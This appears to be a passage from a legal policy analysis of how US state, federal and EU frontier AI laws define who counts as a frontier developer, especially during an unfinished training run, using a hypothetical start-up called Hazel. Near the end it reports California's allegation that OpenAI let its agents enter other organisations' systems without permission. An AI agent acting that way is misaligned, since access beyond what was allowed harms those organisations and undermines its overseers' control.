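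The clause never became law. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omits it and covers only a person that "has trained at least one frontier model". Under that version, a company attempting its first frontier run would have had no duties until it had trained the model. The 50,000 chips in the usual example cost $3 million a day at $2.50 per chip-hour, so the developer would pass the $100 million spending test on day 34 and 10^26 operations on day 58. But one could argue that it does not count as a person that "has trained" a frontier model until the run ends on day 69.

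Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 only after agreeing with lawmakers to replace most of it. Two law firms give different accounts of how the replacement defines a frontier developer. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes one as a person who "has trained" a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) includes those who have "initiated the training" of one.

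Davis Wright Tremaine is right, but its summary is incomplete too. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps both of California's clauses. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. It also keeps California's threshold, cumulative rule and past tense in "was trained". A New York court would therefore face the same question of whether an unfinished model can be a frontier model, and each state's courts may look at the other's decisions.

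California leaves open whether companies that split a training run count as one person. New York's definition of "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so East and West, the sister companies that each perform half of a run, would very likely count as one person there, with a combined total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a public university is not covered.

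A newcomer covered early has fewer duties in New York than in California. The March 2025 bill would have protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks, but none of the amended Act's ten sections is devoted to employees. For a small company midway through its first run, the main duties are to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days) and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that it and SB 53 could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has directed agencies by executive order to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

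### Illinois drops the intent clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the third law in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, after California's and New York's. The three laws share a threshold and most of their definitions but differ on unfinished training.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations. It keeps California's initiation clause, but in the present tense, and legislators chose to leave out the intent clause. The first Senate amendment copied California's "has used, or intends to use", and the second, which the General Assembly received on 19 May, replaced it with the wording that became law.

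A newcomer could use this history to argue that plans do not count in Illinois, since the legislature considered the intent wording and removed it. California's intent clause is also the best evidence that "frontier model" in California's law includes a model still in training, and Illinois courts will not have that evidence.

However, the Illinois initiation clause, like California's, would have almost no effect if a frontier model existed only after 10^26 operations, so a court has to ask how large the run is going to be. It could look at the developer's plan or wait to see how large the run turned out to be, and the Illinois text does not favour either approach. Judging by the outcome is more plausible in Illinois than in California, where the definition expressly mentions intention.

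Because Illinois uses the present tense, a company that no longer "trains" anything could also argue that the law has stopped covering it. In California, by contrast, a company that "has trained" a frontier model seems to remain a frontier developer permanently. The Illinois argument is weak, though, because the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which is usually after training has finished. If a company stopped being a frontier developer when training ended, it would usually owe no report.

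Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) also deletes two sentences about modified models. The first would have excluded the original developer when an unaffiliated person creates a modified version of its model, which resembles the clarification that the California Chamber of Commerce requested but did not get. The second would have included that unaffiliated person if they met the definition themselves. Like California, Illinois therefore relies on its general wording to determine whether downstream firms are covered. The own-use reading is somewhat weaker in Illinois because the definition no longer refers to computing power that "the person has used".

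For large companies, though, Illinois adds a duty that begins with development and has no equivalent in California. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A bank with $2 billion in revenue that planned its first frontier training run at an Illinois data centre would need to file before starting it, assuming that the planned model counts as a frontier model. The agency would then know months before any release that the bank was developing a frontier model.

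The remaining duties start later. The bank would not need a published safety framework until January 2028, and its first independent audit would be due then or 90 days after it qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever was later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law as a whole takes effect, the same day as New York's.

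### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is a House bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to committee on 23 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model "using" more than 10^26 operations. It has no intent clause. SB 53 had almost the same wording in July 2025, so it is again unclear whether operations not yet performed count toward the threshold.

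That doubt would matter more under the federal bill than in California, because the bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Its definition includes theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt. Both can happen during training. If thieves copied a newcomer's weights on day 10, the company would have to report the theft only if its half-trained model was already a frontier model.

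The bill has three tiers, which depend on what a developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Developers would recalculate these totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would change tier sooner than under California's calendar-year test. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, every frontier developer would have to produce transparency and incident reports, and large ones would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register.

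Only past spending counts, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause also covers a company that plans to spend $1 billion in the current year. The 69-day run in the usual example costs about $207 million, so a developer would need nearly five of them in three years to reach the large tier through such runs alone. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, which is longer than the run itself.

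A developer must pass both tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory with billions from investors but almost no revenue stays in the bottom one. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* raised this objection to an earlier federal draft, citing Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as its example. The July bill lowers the revenue threshold but does not remove the problem.

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, goes furthest towards covering preparation. In the copy on Congress.wiki, its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Reserving chips or preparing data for a particular run could well be such a step, although neither starts training under SB 53. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request.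 One drawback of the wording is that a company that took some preparatory steps and then dropped the project might already have been covered.

The newest proposals focus more on release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the bill, a developer could train a model without approval but would risk being unable to sell it.

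The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still seeking comments on the text of the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers over dangerous models, but gives no computing threshold. Transformer reports that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might see a training run while it was under way, whether or not the Act's definition of a developer covered planned training.

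Federal law could also displace the state definitions. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", which might have left California's and New York's intent clauses with no effect. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Transformer reports that neither the new version nor the other two proposals would override stronger state laws. None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

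### The European duty to notify

Of the rules compared here, the EU's AI Act is the only one in force that requires a developer to tell a regulator about a model before its training ends. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets that condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

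The European test is whether a company knows it will pass the threshold, whereas California's is whether it intends to. The two tests usually give the same result, since a company that has ordered a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations both intends and expects to pass either threshold. They can differ when a plan is uncertain. A company might intend to reach 1.1 × 10^25 operations but doubt that its money will last, so it arguably does not yet know that it will pass the European threshold.

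A provider cannot avoid the duty by failing to estimate how much computing power it will use. According to a recital to the Act, developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins.

Before a run, a developer applies the usual two methods to planned figures. It knows from its reservation how many chips it will have and for how long. It has to forecast their utilisation and the computing power it will need for reinforcement learning and other later training. It can measure utilisation in short trials. If utilisation in the usual example were 35% instead of 40%, the chips would perform only about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in the 69 days.

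The guidelines allow an error of 30% in these estimates. A run planned at twelve times the European threshold would still exceed it with an error of that size, but a run planned at 9 × 10^24 operations could use as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider of the smaller model would need to update its estimate during the run and notify the Commission if the total was going to exceed 10^25.

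The duty to notify applies only to a "provider", a term that depends on placing a model on the European market, so a company that trains a model purely for customers elsewhere does not have to notify anyone. A provider can also argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite its size. The provider can continue training while the Commission considers the notification.

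### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers coverage | Do plans count? | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Companies | Developing a model, or showing an intent to | Yes, before training | 10^26 for most models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | American companies | A run, or a plan for one within six months | Yes, before training | 10^26 | Never finalised |
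| SB 1047 | Developers | Preparing to begin training | Yes, before training | 10^26, and a cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 bill | Newcomers | Setting out to train | Yes, before training | 10^26, and a cost over $100 million | Clause dropped before passage |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Large developers | Having trained a frontier model | No | 10^26, and a cost over $100 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
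| SB 53 | Any person | Starting to train | Yes, once training starts | 10^26 | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Any non-governmental person | Starting to train | Yes, once training starts | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any non-governmental person | Starting to train | Not expressly | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| S. 2938 | Developers | Taking steps to start a run | Probably, once there are concrete steps | 10^26 | Pending |
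| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Entities in interstate or foreign commerce | Starting to train | Not expressly | 10^26 | Pending; since revised |
| EU AI Act | Providers | Meeting the threshold, or knowing that the model will | Yes, before training | 10^25 | In force |

### A newcomer on day 10

Suppose Hazel, a start-up with plenty of investors' money but no revenue, starts its first frontier training run in February 2027. It plans to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips over 69 days. Its engineers work in New York, its rented chips are in Illinois, and it intends to sell the model in California and Europe. By day 10, it has performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations and spent about $30 million.

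Hazel should already have notified the European Commission. Its model passed 10^25 operations on day 6, but the two weeks for giving notice began when Hazel knew that it would. If its directors approved the plan on 1 December, the notice was due by 15 December, well before the run began.

In California and New York, Hazel has been a frontier developer since day 1 if courts count the model it intends to produce. Both states require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but if thieves copied Hazel's weights on day 10, it would not have to report the theft to either state unless the theft caused a death or injury.

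Hazel's status under Illinois law is less certain. It has plainly started training a model, and it is covered if what counts is the model it plans to build. If a court looks at the outcome instead, Hazel's status on day 10 depends on whether it finishes training. If it ran out of money on day 23, it would never have been a frontier developer under Illinois law. A careful company would assume that it was covered. Even if covered, Hazel would not need to file a disclosure statement, because Illinois requires one only from large developers and Hazel has no revenue.

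The July text of the FRONTIER Act would raise the same doubt as the Illinois law about whether Hazel is covered. If it did cover Hazel, it would put the company in the bottom tier and require it to report stolen weights. The RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 would not have covered Hazel yet, but the March 2025 bill would have required the company to publish a safety protocol before launch.

A week before it started training, Hazel would have had no duties in California, New York or Illinois, even with its chips reserved and its configuration file finished. Under those states' laws, it can also finish training without telling them that the model exists, unless it has a critical safety incident.

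## Showing who is covered and revising the definition

Hazel, the start-up in the last example, can finish its first frontier run and start selling the model without telling California how much computing power it used. SB 53 has no register of frontier developers, so each company decides whether the Act applies to it. If a company wrongly decides that it doesn't, someone else has to show that the company used more than 10^26 operations or started a run intending to.

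Suppose Hazel releases its model in May 2027, publishes no transparency report and tells reporters that it stayed below the threshold.

### What companies publish

Even if Hazel published the documents that the Act requires, they would not show whether it is covered. The California Legislature listed seven items for every developer's transparency report, including the release date and the supported languages, but not the amount of computing power. A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, which don't include that amount either. A company that understated its total computing power would break the rule on false statements only if it also misled people about catastrophic risk.

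Most of what developers send to the state is confidential. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each produce a yearly report on what they have received, but the information must be anonymised and combined. State officials may therefore know which companies consider themselves covered when the public does not.

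A published framework is good evidence that a company is covered if it mentions SB 53, since the state can use a company's own statements against it in court. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presented it as its framework for the California law, which comes close to admitting that it is covered. A framework that doesn't mention SB 53 is weaker evidence, because the Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, and a company well below the threshold might publish one to reassure its customers.

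OpenAI has also more or less accepted the label. When a watchdog group accused it of violating the Act, it told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If it had thought the Act did not apply, it could have said so. In May 2026 it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

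Other people's descriptions of a company are much weaker evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) calls Anthropic "a frontier model developer", but only in a list of the bill's supporters, where staff had no reason to check the company's computing power.

### Estimates from outside

An outsider checking Hazel's claim would start with engineers' two methods, but with worse information. Suppose journalists report that Hazel rented 50,000 chips for 69 days. If the outsider assumes utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total is between 8.9 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a range too wide to show whether the claim is true. The other method requires the number of parameters and training tokens, and many companies keep both secret.

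Researchers can also compare a model's test scores with those of models whose total training computation is known. This comparison gets less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a new model may match an older one with much less computation. The price and speed of a model's answers give some idea of how many parameters it uses for each token, but a company can sell answers at a loss or run the model on faster chips.

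When a developer publishes little, an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The table assumes a 90% chance that the true total is within a factor of three of the estimate, with errors in either direction equally likely.

| Outside estimate (operations) | Chance that the true total is above 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 61% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 95% |

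In a civil case, the state generally has to prove that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 would barely meet that standard even if the judge accepted every assumption behind it. Outside estimates are more useful for deciding which companies to investigate.

### How many models are above the threshold

CSIS put the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at three as of May 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the computation used to train them. Mondaq's note on the Illinois law, which Governor Pritzker signed in July, refers to "a handful". It reports that analysts expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

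The public count is probably too low. A database cannot include a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and the most advanced models are often unreleased. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI is developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Researchers may also lack enough information to estimate how much computing power was used to train a model that is on sale. And if they count only pretraining, they will miss models that cross the threshold during reinforcement learning. The count may also include some models that are below 10^26 operations.

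It is too early to say whether the projection for 2027 was right, partly because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Even if it means the end, the count would have to grow tenfold, from three in May to 30, in about 20 months. That means doubling every six months, whereas the same projection implies doubling only about every 13 months between 2027 and 2030. So if three was the true number in May, the projection looks too high. But if developers had already trained a dozen such models and kept most of the details private, 30 by the end of 2027 would be quite plausible.

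These figures count models rather than frontier developers, and a company that trains several frontier models is still one developer. For SB 53, the more useful number would be how many companies have at least one model above the threshold or are training their first.

### Employees and subpoenas

Hazel's employees could settle the question quickly, but SB 53 protects them poorly when coverage is in dispute. Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that Hazel passed 10^26 operations, and Hazel dismisses her for it. The Act prohibits retaliation only by a frontier developer. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke the law, even if she is wrong about that, but not if she is wrong about whether her employer is a frontier developer. If Hazel's true total was 9.5 × 10^25, and it never intended to go further, she has no claim under SB 53.

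An employee must work on safety risks to be a "covered employee", but the people who best know the developer's total computing power may be those who schedule the chips or pay the bills.

California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap by protecting employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. An employee can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the committee staff note that the office must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during its initial review. Employees may still be afraid to speak up. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

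The Attorney General can also demand records before filing a lawsuit. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and later complained that the company had handed over very little. He can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time.

A subpoena about coverage could be much narrower than one about every security incident at a company. The state would need the run's configuration, the chip logs, any estimate the company made and, if the run was unfinished, evidence of what the company intended. Records from a cloud provider could confirm when the chips were in use. If Hazel still refused to explain a credible estimate that its model was above the threshold, California's Evidence Code would let a court consider that refusal.

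To win a penalty under SB 53, the state must also prove that the developer's revenue puts it in the upper tier, which is easy if the company publishes its accounts. Hazel has no revenue, so the Attorney General could not fine it under the Act even if he proved that it was a frontier developer.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, does not appear to depend on SB 53. It makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the first alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

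The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could use its claim under that law to argue that OpenAI violated SB 53. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) says the claim is about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, which the state can prove without showing that OpenAI violated another statute.

The Attorney General had good reasons to choose these laws. State officials had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and neither claim requires proof of how much computing power OpenAI used. But the penalties are smaller. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. With two named defendants, the state would have to prove 200 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

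The suit also avoids the question of which company in a group is the developer. It names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants to be identified later, and calls them all "OpenAI". In a case under SB 53, the state would have to show which of them trained the model and used the computing power.

OpenAI does not seem to have disputed that it is a frontier developer. It told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This complaint about fairness suggests that OpenAI sees itself as one of the major laboratories.

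Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants "Frontier AI Companies" and uses "frontier" to mean the leading edge of AI capability. SB 53 defines "frontier developer" by computing power, so a court could accept the groups' label without deciding whether any of the five companies meets that definition.

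The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements, including a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A prospectus could also help show that a company is a frontier developer, because a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about important legal risks.

No court has ruled on the state's claims against OpenAI, and no court or state agency seems to have published an interpretation of "frontier developer".

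### The Department of Technology's review

The Legislature told the California Department of Technology, which otherwise approves and oversees the state's own IT projects, to review the definition. The department must send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" describes companies at the frontier, and whether the upper tier contains the well-resourced companies.

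The recommendations have no legal effect until the Legislature acts on them. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, so the first review is unlikely to change anyone's duties for at least a year, unless two-thirds of each house votes to pass the change as an urgent law that takes effect immediately.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have given the Attorney General more power. From 2027, his regulations would have defined "large developer", with the bill's own definition applying until then or until he adopted one, whichever came later. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis from that month, if he concluded that poorer companies, or companies well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature and could not have added them to the definition himself.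 The enacted law's findings still acknowledge that such companies may one day need further legislation.

The Legislature, which can pass a bill every year, may be no slower than a regulator at revising the definition. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, a note for the Institute for Law & AI, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) report federal agencies' estimates that writing a rule takes between six months and more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration's average was three and a half years. California has its own procedures, so its timelines may differ.

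The better argument for regulations is that a technical correction would not have to compete with hundreds of other bills or get through more lobbying. But it is uncomfortable for the official who sues companies under a law to decide which companies it covers. The September amendments removed that problem, but they also left only the Legislature able to fix even a small mistake in the definition.

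### Three tests for the definition

The July bill required the Attorney General to consider three things when revising the definition: whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, whether the rule is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The enacted law requires the Department of Technology to consider the same three things, and also how easily people can tell whether a particular model is covered. These tests resemble the ones that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* used to compare thresholds.

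The present definition does fairly well on early warning and badly on verification.

| Part of the definition | Can a developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Usually, unless the plan is close to the threshold | The number is; the counting rules are not | Only roughly |
| "Initiated the training of" | Yes, because it chooses the launch date | Mostly, if starting means launching the main job | Rarely, before the model's release |
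| "Intends to use" | Yes, if it has a firm plan | Not if the plan is conditional | Hardly at all without internal records |

The cumulative rule makes early warning less reliable, because a company may decide long after the original run to add enough training to cross the threshold. It would still know that it was going to cross before starting the extra training. A company that builds on someone else's model has a harder problem, because it may not know how much computing power the original developer used or whether that counts towards its own total.

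The tests conflict most clearly over the intent clause. The clause lets a company know its status on the first day of a run, but outsiders cannot observe what the company plans. Dropping it, as Illinois did, would reduce the need to prove what a company intended, but would leave a newcomer's status uncertain until it passes the threshold.

A written estimate would prevent much of this conflict. The Department of Technology could recommend that anyone starting a large run record its planned size beforehand, keep the record for several years and update it if the plan changes. The duty would have to begin below 10^26, perhaps at 5 × 10^25, so that a company could not avoid it by claiming that it was never near the threshold. The Attorney General could then compare the estimate with the chip logs. The public still could not check the estimate, but the Act calls only for definitions that "parties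 other than the frontier developer" can verify, and an independent auditor would qualify.

California may soon have more of those auditors. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law changes who is a frontier developer, but checking a computing total is much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

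The Legislature could also shift the burden of proof, as it did for retaliation cases in SB 53. Once the state had produced a credible estimate above 10^26 operations, a company would count as a frontier developer unless its records showed otherwise. An honest company with good records could answer in a day. The main risk is that a bad estimate might force a small firm to disclose sensitive information, so a court would need to keep the records confidential.

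### Proposals to change the scope

Lawyers at Orrick expect the current definition to cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper, and say the Act's yearly review is meant to address this "scope creep". If more than 200 models pass 10^26 by 2030, many of them will be well behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would exclude those models and fit the instruction to keep the definition at the frontier. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 does not become safer when other models overtake it. The department will have to decide whether "frontier" means ahead of other models or capable of serious harm, and the first meaning fits the wording of its instructions better.

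A definition could keep up with the leading models by comparing other models with them. Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest a parallel with generic drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration approves by comparing them with drugs already on the market. Under such a rule, a model might count as a frontier model if it was about as capable as the best existing ones. This would cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train, but it would not give early warning, because a developer cannot know before training how capable its own model or its competitors' will be.

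Curl's proposal in Lawfare to cover only companies with a substantial AI development business would exclude most ordinary businesses. It would also complicate the rule, because someone would have to decide when a company like Cursor stops being a software business that uses AI and becomes an AI developer.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation is more worried about differences between states. Michigan's pending House Bill 4668, for example, uses a spending test instead of a computing threshold. A company meets the test by spending at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model. The foundation wants states to follow the same national and international standards so that developers don't face a different definition in each state.

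SB 53 partly requires this already. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with it, as far as the Act's purposes allow. But there may be little to align with. Mondaq notes that a recent order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency. An executive order may not count as a "law or regulation", and if the director's criteria were secret, coverage would be harder to verify than under California's definition.

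In the EU, the European Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. California could publish a similar list of frontier developers, so that employees, customers and journalists would know who was covered. The state would have to be careful with companies still training a model, because listing them would reveal that they were attempting a frontier run.

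The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report gives examples of decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks, and the first is which companies to cover. Ziosi and colleagues urge the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The report's summary does not propose a new threshold. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

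Taken literally, the recommendations of Newsom's expert panel go further than any of these proposals. Random Lengths News reports that the panel's recommendations of 18 November call for the state to set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. "All AI companies" may just mean the large ones. But a law that required testing during training would need a way to find a company like Hazel while its training run was still going, and SB 53 doesn't currently give the state a way to do that.
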